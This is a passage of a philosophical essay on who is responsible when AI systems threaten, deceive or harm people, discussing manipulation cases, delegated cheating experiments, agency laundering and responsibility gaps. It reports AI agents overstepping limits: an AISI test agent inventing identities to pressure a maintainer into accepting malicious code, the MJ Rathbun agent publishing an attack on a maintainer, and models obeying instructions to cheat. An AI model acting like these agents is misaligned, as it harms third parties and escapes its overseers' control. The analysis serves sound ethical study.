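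These results suggest that complaints are an unreliable way to detect lost autonomy. The better-paid players complained of unfairness when a human underrated them, while players who earned about 40 per cent less from an algorithm mostly accepted it. *The algorithmic management paradox* notes that platforms often let workers choose when to log in while monitoring them continuously and limiting their appeals, so a courier who values his flexible hours may report plenty of autonomy until he wants to contest a suspension.

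### Whether a steered person is responsible

Suppose that one Friday the courier sees another rider lying hurt in the road and rides past because stopping would make him late. If he believed the scheduler's warning, he has a partial but weak excuse, since a stranger's life matters more than his account. It is harder to judge a courier who was under no threat but had learned from a year of messages to value punctuality above everything else. On Frankfurt's view he is responsible because he did what he wanted to do, however he came to want it.

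Derk Pereboom's four-case argument challenges views of this kind. A man called Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. Plum endorses the desire he acts on, he can respond to reasons, and the killing fits his character. The cases differ in what made him reason selfishly:

1. Neuroscientists control his brain directly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life.
3. His family and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist.
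4. Nobody manipulated him, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

Pereboom holds that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. He argues that no difference between one case and the next could explain why Plum deserves blame in one but not the other, since factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either, and that nobody would deserve blame if determinism were true. This conclusion covers only deserved blame, and Pereboom accepts that others may protect themselves from Plum and ask him to change.

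Pereboom describes a variant of the early cases in which a machine that formed by chance, without a designer, produces the same states in Plum's brain. He thinks Plum is no more to blame in this variant, and uses it to answer the objection that Plum is blameless in the early cases because other people were using him. If he is right, the courier's excuse doesn't depend on whether the messages came from a scheming manager, an intentional AI system or a program with no aims. In many theories the courier's freedom does depend on the source, so his responsibility would differ from his freedom in this respect.

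Alfred Mele doubts that determinism explains our reaction to the manipulation cases. He alters them so that the manipulation has a small chance of incapacitating Plum instead of leading him to kill. Nothing then determines that Plum will decide to kill, but he still seems blameless when he does, so the manipulation is probably what excuses him. Mele thinks people aren't responsible for acting on values they can't shed if they acquired those values in a way that bypassed their ability to assess them. A machine nobody designed could also bypass that ability, so Mele can accept Pereboom's variant without accepting that determinism would excuse everyone.

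John Martin Fischer holds that someone is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is his own. Whether it is his own depends partly on his history. Fischer also distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness. A manipulated Plum might be an appropriate person to hold to account but not deserve blame, because he acquired his character in such a strange way. Fischer sees no reason to think that determinism alone makes anyone's history strange in this sense.

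Michael McKenna starts with the fourth case instead of the first. The Plum in that case could be any ordinary person in a deterministic world, and it isn't obvious that such a person is blameless. McKenna argues that if the cases don't differ in any relevant way, we shouldn't be sure that Plum is blameless in the first case either, as long as the manipulation leaves him with all the abilities of an ordinary agent. Many people will find it hard to blame a man whose brain others are controlling, but McKenna's argument shows that Pereboom needs more than a reaction to the first case.

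The courier is in a better position than any of the manipulated Plums. He can mute the app, ask his colleagues whether they are really disappointed, and use a day off to think about his priorities. The messages influence his values without bypassing his ability to assess them, so on Mele's view he remains responsible for riding past, and Fischer would probably agree. Someone less able to resist would have a better excuse. This matters because the models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to pick out vulnerable users.

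Blaming the courier doesn't make the company less to blame, since two parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm. But survey participants seem to treat responsibility more like something to divide up. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As involvement rose from low to high, the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios also gave the human less authority when AI was more involved, so some of this shift may be reasonable.

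It would be less reasonable to excuse people just because a decision no longer feels like theirs. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some Claude users disowned messages the assistant had written, but they had still chosen to send them, and they were the ones who owed an apology if a message hurt someone.

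## When the restriction is the principal's act

A company can say that its software, not its managers, threatened the courier, just as some Claude users disowned messages they had sent. The strength of this defense depends on whether the company ordered the threat, set a goal that made threats foreseeable, set a goal without being able to foresee threats, or forbade them.

Five things could link the company to the threat in version 3: its instructions, the authority it gave the scheduler, its foresight, its power to prevent the threat, and its benefit from it. The table covers the first four. The company benefits in every row because the courier works the evening shift.

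| What the company did | Instruction | Authority given | Foresight | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the threat | To threaten | To threaten | Yes | Yes |
| Set a goal and could foresee threats | To fill shifts | To send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Set a goal and couldn't foresee threats | To fill shifts | To send messages | No | Only by general precautions |
| Forbade threats | Not to threaten | To send other messages | Probably, since it thought of a ban | Depends on whether the ban works |

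Benefit is the weakest of these links. A rival app benefits if the courier gets angry enough to switch companies, but it hasn't threatened him. The power to prevent the threat isn't enough by itself either, since the phone network could have blocked the message.

### Orders and goals

If a manager tells the scheduler to threaten the courier, the manager has threatened the courier, just as if he had typed the message himself. This is true whether or not the scheduler is an agent. If the manager had given the same order to a human dispatcher, the threat would still have been the manager's, though also the dispatcher's.

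An instruction makes a restriction the principal's act only if the principal has some authority or control over the person or system that carries it out. If a passer-by shouts at the dispatcher to threaten couriers and she does, the threat is mainly hers. If a hacker takes over the scheduler and orders a threat, the threat is the hacker's act, even though the message carries the company's name. The threat doesn't have to bring any benefit, so a manager who threatens a courier out of spite has still threatened him, even if the company loses a good worker as a result.

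Now suppose the manager only tells the scheduler to fill Friday's shift, but the company's engineers have seen it invent threats in tests. Philosophers often distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee, as when a dentist foresees pain without aiming at it. But the dentist still hurts the patient and needs a good reason to do so. The company's position is worse, because the threat is a means to its goal, whereas the pain doesn't help the dentist treat the tooth. A company that authorizes the scheduler to write to couriers, knowing it will threaten some of them to fill shifts, has accepted threats as a way of doing so. Foresight and authorization together seem enough to make the threat the company's act.

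Even if threats were rare in testing, the company can't excuse each one as a surprise when it could have predicted the weekly total. Suppose the scheduler invented a threat in one of every thousand test messages, and it now sends 5,000 messages a week. The company should then expect about five threats a week, even though any particular courier is unlikely to get one.

A company that never ran the tests didn't accept the threats, because it didn't know about them, but it could easily have found out. Its fault is carelessness, unless it avoided testing so that it wouldn't know. In that case, it is hard to see why it should be treated better than a company that knew.

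### Experiments on delegating dishonesty

Managers may prefer to set goals because a goal lets them get a result without saying how to achieve it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this idea in experiments on cheating (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In their first study, 597 Americans each saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Reporting all ten rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

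Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a simple program, in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it's a 2, report a 2". They could train the program on one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. Or they could set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

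| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing "if it's a 2, report a 6". *Tempted to cheat*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with members of the team, calls this "moral wiggle room". Participants who used a vaguer interface probably still foresaw the false reports. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would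 report, the most common answers were right.

The 15 per cent figure may make people look more willing to cheat than they were. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. The main results also held when the researchers used the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, but random settings would have inflated those reports too.

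A third study compared human and machine agents. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both, and recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents. The people writing the instructions didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar study, in which participants reported income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the difference was significant but small. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent.

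The agents themselves differed much more. Across the two studies, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task.

These experiments measured cheating, which took money from a research budget and a charity but didn't take away anyone's options. A manager who has met the courier might be more reluctant to have him threatened than a participant is to claim a few extra cents, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often companies will threaten people through software. It is still plausible that managers would ask for more wrongdoing when they don't have to describe it, and that a human intermediary would sometimes refuse. If a company replaces its dispatchers with a scheduler, a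 courier may lose the protection of a dispatcher who wouldn't have sent the message.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment without AI in which people who could delegate a decision about sharing money tended to choose the agents who would give away least. But the paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about averting a shared loss, so the effect of delegation depends on the task.

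In a follow-up study, *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) asked whether onlookers excuse people who act through a machine. They showed 300 observers the instructions that principals had given to a human or an AI agent. The observers could pay to flag an instruction, which sent the principal's gain to a charity instead. They flagged more often when the request was more unethical, but it made no difference whether the request went to a human or an AI. At least in this setting, people didn't think that using a machine excused the principal. But these observers could read the instruction, unlike a courier, who usually sees only the message.

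### Agency laundering

A company can take advantage of this by presenting its own decision as the software's. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which someone mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legal business so that nobody asks where it came from. On their definition, someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

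1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They ensure that something or someone else, such as a program or a committee, is partly the cause of what happens in that area.
3. They present this other process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure how far they caused the results themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to give an adequate account of things they are responsible for.

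One of their cases is Uber's surge pricing, under which fares rise when many passengers want rides and few drivers are working. Uber's app predicts when this will happen and encourages drivers to go out. If enough of them do, the shortage disappears and so do the higher fares. A driver who went to Times Square on New Year's Eve because of the app's advice may therefore earn the ordinary rate. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price."

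The market explanation is partly true, since demand for rides does vary, and this helps make it effective. But Uber designed the pricing system, predicted the surge and used the prediction to attract the drivers who ended it. Uber owes those drivers an explanation of its choices, and Rubel and colleagues argue that talking about the market deflects calls for one.

They don't think Uber launders its agency when its app tells drivers that they are close to their daily earnings goal. Critics call these reminders manipulative, but Uber has openly described them as a way to get people to drive more. Someone can therefore manipulate people without laundering their own agency. Agency can also be laundered when the decision itself is justified. If a company rightly suspends a courier for stealing food but tells him that "the algorithm" decided, when a manager did, it has misled him about whom to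 question.

Honest delegation can look almost the same from outside as delegation meant to avoid blame. Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department chair who wants to drop a subject. To avoid its teachers' anger, the chair hands the decision to a committee whose members all want to drop it, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. In a second version, the chair also wants to drop the subject and knows how any committee will vote, but appoints one out of a sincere belief that departments should govern themselves. The subject is dropped in both versions, but in the second the chair has to explain only the choice to let a committee decide, and can do so honestly.

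This distinction depends on the chair's motives, which the rest of the department can't see. A courier has the same problem with a company that says it leaves scheduling to its software. He could check whether the company accepts the software's decisions even when it dislikes them. If managers once overruled the scheduler within the hour for offering couriers generous bonuses, but have let it threaten couriers for months, the company hasn't really handed over the decision. He could also ask who set the scheduler's goal and what the company knew about how the scheduler pursued it. A company that delegates honestly should be able to tell him.

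### Whether an agent in between excuses the principal

A company might instead explain exactly how its scheduler works and still deny responsibility, arguing that the scheduler is an agent and made its own choice. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give this defence some support. If a builder leaves a ladder outside a house and a burglar climbs it, we usually say that the burglar caused the theft and the ladder only made it possible. According to *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré hold that lawyers' judgments about causes rest on ordinary distinctions like this one, so their account bears on morality as well as law.

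*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, quotes their rule. A second person's intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed", if the second person means to exploit the situation the first created, and if the two aren't acting in concert. This suggests a dilemma about the scheduler:

- If it isn't an agent, it is a tool, and the company can call a threat that nobody foresaw a malfunction.
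- If it is an agent, the threat was its own deliberate act, which breaks the chain between the company and the courier.

The company seems to have an excuse either way. Worse, its excuse would improve as its software became more capable of acting for itself.

But people who direct human agents don't usually escape responsibility like this. Rubel and colleagues retell Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the lives and property lost, even though the captain is certainly an agent. The story shows only that a principal may have to put things right even when someone else is to blame, not that the employer wrecked the ship or was blamed for the wreck.

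A commander's order is a better test of whose act it was. Suppose an officer orders his soldiers to burn down a village, and they do so deliberately, knowing that people live there. The soldiers are to blame, but hardly anyone would say that this relieves the officer of blame. Hart and Honoré can agree, because the officer and his soldiers act in concert. The same seems true if, without mentioning fire, he tells a platoon known for burning houses to clear the village by dawn.

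The soldiers are doing the officer's work, whereas the burglar has plans of his own. The scheduler is also doing the company's work when it threatens the courier to fill a shift. Even if it chose the threat freely, it isn't exploiting a situation the company happened to create.

A subordinate can stop acting for the principal. If the officer forbids burning and one soldier sets fire to a house to settle a private grudge, the fire is the soldier's act. The officer is then responsible only for how he supervised the soldier, including whether he had any warning and what he did afterwards. A scheduler that threatened couriers to stop engineers from replacing it would be more like this soldier than one that threatened couriers to get a Friday evening covered.

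The rule also requires the second agent to have more than goals. Glanville Williams, a legal scholar who defended a similar view, described the person who breaks the chain of causation as someone of responsible years and sound mind who fully knows what he is doing. If an adult sends a six-year-old into a shop to take sweets, the child acts on beliefs and goals, but we would call the adult the thief. To excuse the company, the scheduler would therefore have to be a moral agent and not just an intentional one, and few people think current systems are moral agents.

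Even if it were one, the company could still be an accomplice. Williams thought the law needs rules about accomplices because a free act breaks the causal chain, so the law couldn't otherwise hold responsible those who encouraged the act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that a person can both help cause another's crime and be complicit in it. On either view, an officer can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that his soldiers had free will.

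The article also casts doubt on the rule itself. It mentions a police officer who shot at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a human shield. The officer acted freely enough to be negligent, yet this didn't relieve the suspect of responsibility. The article concludes that judgments about who caused a harm involve several factors, including what people foresaw and intended.

Calling the scheduler an agent therefore doesn't excuse a company that ordered a threat or could have foreseen one. The excuse that the scheduler malfunctioned needs a separate answer because it depends on the threat being unforeseeable.

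### Restrictions the principal couldn't foresee

The suspension in version 2 is still the company's act, because the company authorised its software to suspend couriers and only the reason was unforeseeable. In the same way, a manager who signs a pile of dismissal letters without reading them has dismissed everyone named in them, even if one name is there because of a typing error.

In version 3, the company gave its scheduler authority to send messages, but a threat is a different kind of act from a shift reminder. If the company couldn't have foreseen threats, it is much harder to say that it threatened the courier. Much then depends on what the company does when it finds out. If it tells him at once that the warning was false and releases him from the shift, it has disowned the threat. If it says nothing because it needs him on Friday, it is using the threat, and from then on the company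 itself is deceiving him.

A principal might also intend a result without foreseeing how it will happen. Suppose a manager wants to get rid of couriers who have joined a union, so he tells the scheduler to favour "committed" couriers. The scheduler drops the union members because they tend to take Sundays off, which the manager didn't know. *Novus Actus and Beyond* notes that courts hold people responsible for consequences they intended, even when these come about in an unforeseeable way. That seems right here too, since the manager gave the instruction in order to exclude those couriers.

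Whether a principal could have foreseen something depends on how we describe it. A company might be unable to predict a threat about the courier's account but able to predict that a program with a target, a messaging tool and no supervisor will eventually do something to couriers that nobody approved.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, raises this problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute set AI agents a simulated hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer,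 who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

This was an attempt at interference in Pettit's sense. The false identities misrepresented the maintainer's options by making harmful code look like an ordinary contribution that other people supported.

AISI gave the agent no instruction for or against deceiving anyone. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out what the models could do. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

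AISI says it didn't anticipate the extent and severity of what happened, which is plausible for the invented identities. But it also says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. So it knew there was some risk, and it could have reduced that risk, since it already used more detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI stopped every run three days after the behaviour began, within an hour of an alert from its general security monitoring about unusual traffic.

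AISI has to answer for the risk it created for the maintainer, because the agent was working on AISI's task with access AISI had given it. But AISI didn't impersonate anyone, since it neither intended nor authorized the deception. The agent's own choices don't relieve AISI under Hart and Honoré's rule, because its act may not have been informed. Whether or not the agent was a moral agent, AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

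AISI's response was also close to the opposite of agency laundering. It published the choices that had made the behaviour possible, contacted the people affected and said it intended to have METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review. The account of what AISI knew comes from AISI itself, and outsiders have not yet checked it.

### Restrictions the principal forbade

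Suppose the delivery company writes "never threaten couriers" into the scheduler's instructions, and the scheduler threatens one anyway. The ban limits the scheduler's authority, so the company has a good case that the threat wasn't the company's act. But people usually ban things they can imagine happening. In this respect the company is closer to one that foresaw threats than to one that couldn't have, and it is fair to ask whether the company had reason to think the ban would work.

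Köbis and colleagues tested something similar by adding warnings when participants asked their agent to cheat as much as possible in the die task. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of these requests and three other models with 98 per cent. The researchers tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting, each placed either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request. All of them worked well on GPT-4, the oldest model. For the other three, cheating remained the most common response unless the outright ban came at the end of the request.

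All four models are now out of date. The participants had also asked for cheating, while a company that bans threats may sincerely want to prevent them. Still, the results suggest that a sentence about company values in the standing instructions is weak evidence that the company tried to prevent threats. A better precaution would be to test whether the scheduler obeys the ban when a Friday is understaffed.

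A ban can also conflict with the principal's other actions. A sales director who forbids high-pressure selling but dismisses anyone who misses a target has given his staff two conflicting instructions, and they know he enforces the target. Likewise, if the company judges the scheduler only by how many shifts it fills, the ban may do more to protect the company from criticism than couriers from threats.

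An incident in February 2026 involved a much vaguer ban. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post criticising him. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. Shambaugh could still reject the code, but doing so now came with a public attack on his reputation. On Pettit's list, that would be replacing an option with a worse one.

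The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) quotes the operator's account at length. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication and, according to The Decoder, has apologised to Shambaugh.

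The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a programming god and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Its "only real rule", in cruder words, was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and everything else was allowed. A long personal attack on a volunteer plausibly breaks this rule, but the rule was at most a weak prohibition, because the rest of the file encouraged the agent to be combative and nobody was checking what it published.

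The account may not be true. Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent probability that the agent acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an AI. If the operator directed it, the attack was the operator's act. If the agent acted alone, it matters who wrote the combative lines. Shambaugh thinks the operator may have written them, which would make the attack a predictable result of carelessness, or the agent may have added some itself. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. But the file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so even if the agent added that line, the operator had allowed it to change its own instructions and hadn't kept track of the changes.

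What the operator did next is easier to judge. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to the post, the operator told it to "act more professional" but kept it running for six days after publication, and the operator's account doesn't explain why. Shambaugh adds that the post stayed online even after the agent published an apology. Whoever wrote the attack, the operator knew about it by then and could have taken the post down. Leaving it up was the operator's own choice, made with more knowledge than AISI had while its agents were running.

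The operator calls the project a "social experiment" and claims not to know why the agent "decided" to attack Shambaugh. This comes close to agency laundering, because it presents the attack as the agent's own decision. The operator's account does include the instructions and the personality file, which are much of what an honest explanation would contain. But the operator is still anonymous, so nobody can easily check the account or press the operator on those six days.

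## Whether an AI system can be blamed, and what follows if no one can

The operator of MJ Rathbun claimed not to know why the agent "decided" to attack Scott Shambaugh. But an agent can decide to do something without being to blame for it as an adult would be, just as a six-year-old can decide to take sweets from a shop. If the people behind an AI system took every reasonable precaution, they may not be to blame either, which would leave nobody to blame for a harm that may be serious.

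### Control and knowledge

Most theories of moral responsibility require both control and knowledge. Someone who breaks a window under hypnosis lacks control, and a cook who serves nuts to an allergic customer because the supplier mislabelled a jar lacks knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the knowledge condition as a cognitive property people must have to be open to praise or blame for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people meet this condition for the results of an action if they could and should have been aware of the likely consequences.

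Harry Frankfurt gave a counterexample to the claim that people control an action only if they could have done something else. In it, a man called Jones is considering an action that another man, Black, wants him to perform. Black can interfere with Jones's thinking and will do so if Jones shows any sign of refusing. Jones performs the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones still seems responsible for the action, even though he couldn't have avoided it.

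This is why Fischer requires only that an action come from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. He and Mark Ravizza call this "guidance control". With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, so they focus on the process that produced the action. That process was Jones's ordinary deliberation, which could have led him to refuse if Black hadn't been there.

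Fischer and Ravizza require the process to respond to reasons in an understandable pattern, in which a person who recognises one reason as sufficient also recognises stronger ones. The process doesn't have to respond to every good reason, or hardly any wrongdoer would be responsible. But responding to just one isn't enough, because the response might be erratic. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, someone would refuse to pay a thousand dollars for a basketball ticket but would pay two thousand. A responsible person need not always act on the reasons they recognise, but some of those reasons must be moral.

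Engineers could test the scheduler from version 3 for this pattern by rerunning the short-staffed Friday with different facts about the courier. If the scheduler leaves him alone when he has a cold but threatens him when he is in hospital, it resembles the ticket buyer. If it drops the threat when he might sue, but never because the threat is a lie, it responds to some reasons but not moral ones, and so fails Fischer and Ravizza's test.

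Köbis and colleagues gave four older language models warnings against cheating in a die-rolling task. Three of the four usually cheated unless the warning was an explicit ban at the end of the request. This is some evidence that the models were obeying an instruction rather than responding to moral reasons.

The scheduler might meet the knowledge condition more easily. If its records show that the courier's account is safe, it has information showing that its message is false. By contrast, the agent in AISI's test may not have known that the maintainer it deceived was real. A person who did not know this would have a good excuse.

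### Resentment and apology

P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) starts from how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. We may resent an injury that someone inflicts out of contempt, but not an equally painful accident. Strawson thinks that resentment involves a demand for due regard, and that our practice of holding people responsible is largely a response to how well they meet that demand.

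People can escape resentment in two ways, which Gary Watson called excuses and exemptions. A person is excused if, despite appearances, they didn't disregard anyone, but we can still demand regard from them in general. Exemptions cover people, such as small children, from whom we can't reasonably demand it.

A company that carefully tested its lateness model in version 2 has an excuse for the suspension. The scheduler in version 3 has no obvious excuse, because it lied to get the courier to work. If it isn't blameworthy, that must be because it is exempt. Strawson says we take an "objective attitude" towards exempt people and may see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Engineers already treat language models this way, including by training them.

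Watson explains the exemption by arguing that blame is an early form of communication, so it has a point only if its target can understand the moral message. Michael McKenna describes a longer exchange, in which one person does something morally significant, another responds with blame, and the first then explains the action and perhaps apologizes.

Language models can take part in this exchange, at least in words. The scheduler could admit that it lied, explain why that was wrong and apologise. MJ Rathbun published an apology but its attack on Shambaugh stayed online, and we would doubt the sincerity of a person who did the same. If an instance of the scheduler kept no memory of the courier's complaint, it would be just as likely to threaten someone else the next day.

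The company could fix the memory problem by storing the complaint and including it in every later set of instructions. The courier's blame would then change what the scheduler did. A sceptic could still say that the scheduler hadn't understood the complaint, but would need evidence beyond its words and later conduct.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Watson also distinguished two senses in which people are responsible, and David Shoemaker added a third. In Shoemaker's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each concerns something different about the agent:

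- attributability concerns character, and whether an action reveals it;
- answerability concerns judgement, and what the agent took to be a reason for the action;
- accountability concerns regard for others, and whether we can demand better and respond adversely if we don't get it.

The scheduler has the best case for attributability. If it threatens couriers in most of several hundred runs, however the engineers word its instructions, the threats reflect a stable way of weighing a full schedule against a courier's interests. If changing one sentence in the instructions makes it consistently considerate, it probably has no character for the threats to reflect.

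The scheduler is less clearly answerable. It can give a reason when asked, such as that the shift was short of riders, but it might give the same explanation whatever had caused the threat. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), on people who turn to language models for advice, notes that we can describe what a model tends to favour but can't easily say that it chose a particular word for a particular reason. But people also invent reasons for what they have done, so the scheduler's explanations would have to be much less reliable than people's to show that it isn't answerable at all.

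Accountability seems to require more, because it exposes the agent to demands and possibly to punishment, which raises questions of fairness. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a sadistic dictator's son who is raised to be like his father. JoJo tortures people and is glad that he wants to. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible because his upbringing left him unable to see that he is doing wrong. If a developer trained the scheduler only to fill shifts, it would be in a similar position.

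Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith disagree with Wolf. They think JoJo's cruelty reflects his own judgements about how much other people matter, and that this is enough to hold him accountable. If they are right, the scheduler could be accountable without any grasp of morality, provided its threats express its own judgements. On the more demanding views, current language-model agents probably aren't accountable, although they can satisfy parts of the other two conditions.

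### Suffering and moral understanding

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides philosophers into two groups. Accommodating philosophers allow that an AI system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough for it to reason, interact and make normative judgements. Sceptics hold that current systems lack something necessary for moral agency, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. For example, a calculator that shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 acts in accordance with a good reason, but not for that reason.

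Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) bases a sceptical argument on punishment. To be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame or praise and therefore, Sparrow says, of punishment or reward. We could fine a robot that earned wages, restrain it or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. We would also have to take its suffering seriously enough to think we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. He adds that if they did, armies would have to care about the deaths of their robots as much as those of their soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of building the robots.

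Companies seem to be a counterexample, since we blame them and courts fine them even though they have no feelings. Sparrow could reply that a fine hurts owners and managers, who do have feelings. Another reply, from The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, is that human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors. When others blame us, guilt leads us to change how we represent the situations in which we chose badly. To be useful in social life, robots would need a "machine guilt" with the same function. But a spam filter also corrects itself when a user marks its mistakes, and nobody thinks it feels guilty. To feel guilty, a robot would at least have to represent what it did as a wrong to someone.

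It is harder to say whether this sort of understanding requires consciousness. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp why it is wrong to frighten people without having been afraid. But a doctor who has never had a treatment can know that it is agonising and that it would be wrong to give it needlessly. A language model can probably describe a courier's fear of losing his income better than most managers could. Sceptics will answer that the model doesn't care about the fear, but some managers don't either, and we still blame them.

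*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, can't be morally responsible because they can't bear commitments. A dispatcher who promises the courier a free Saturday is committed to it, and he can hold her to it a week later. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, usually sampling each piece according to its probability, so it might promise the free Saturday in one run and refuse it in the next.

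Chance may also affect what people decide, so sampling alone doesn't rule out a choice. The argument about commitment is stronger, but it applies better to a bare model than to a system built around one. The company could connect its scheduler to a record of promises and make it follow them. But the courier might then reasonably think the company, rather than the scheduler, had made the promises.

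### The argument for a responsibility gap

When the scheduler isn't to blame, someone at the company often will be. But some philosophers think that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody is to blame.

Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that responsibility for ordinary machines depends on control. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Users have control because they know what to expect, either from the manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge.

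Nobody can write a manual that predicts everything a machine will do if it goes on learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The lift wasn't faulty either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

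Sparrow considers a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers aren't to blame if they weren't negligent, especially if they warned the army about the weapon's limits. The commander accepted a risk, as he does when he fires artillery that may miss, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame him. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to fully control but understands too little to deserve punishment.

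The general argument has six steps:

1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. Therefore, no human is morally responsible for those things.
4. The machines aren't morally responsible for them either.
5. When those things include serious harm, someone ought to be morally responsible.
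6. Therefore, there is a responsibility gap.

Sparrow argues that respect requires someone to be responsible. He says the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he expects that societies will have to face the responsibility gap.

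In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that many philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots or their makers, but often neither will deserve it. Danaher separates this "retribution gap" from the problem of who should pay compensation, which he thinks lawmakers can solve with insurance and rules that don't require fault. He also holds that negligence deserves retribution only if it is gross or worse, so a company that was slightly careless with its scheduler could owe the courier money and still leave a retribution gap.

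### Whether anyone has enough control

Daniel Tigard, Peter Königs, and Sebastian Köhler and his co-authors deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap. The easiest premise to deny is that nobody has enough control. The company can't predict every message its scheduler will write, but it fully controls whether the scheduler can write to couriers at all. Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of that type without proper warnings.

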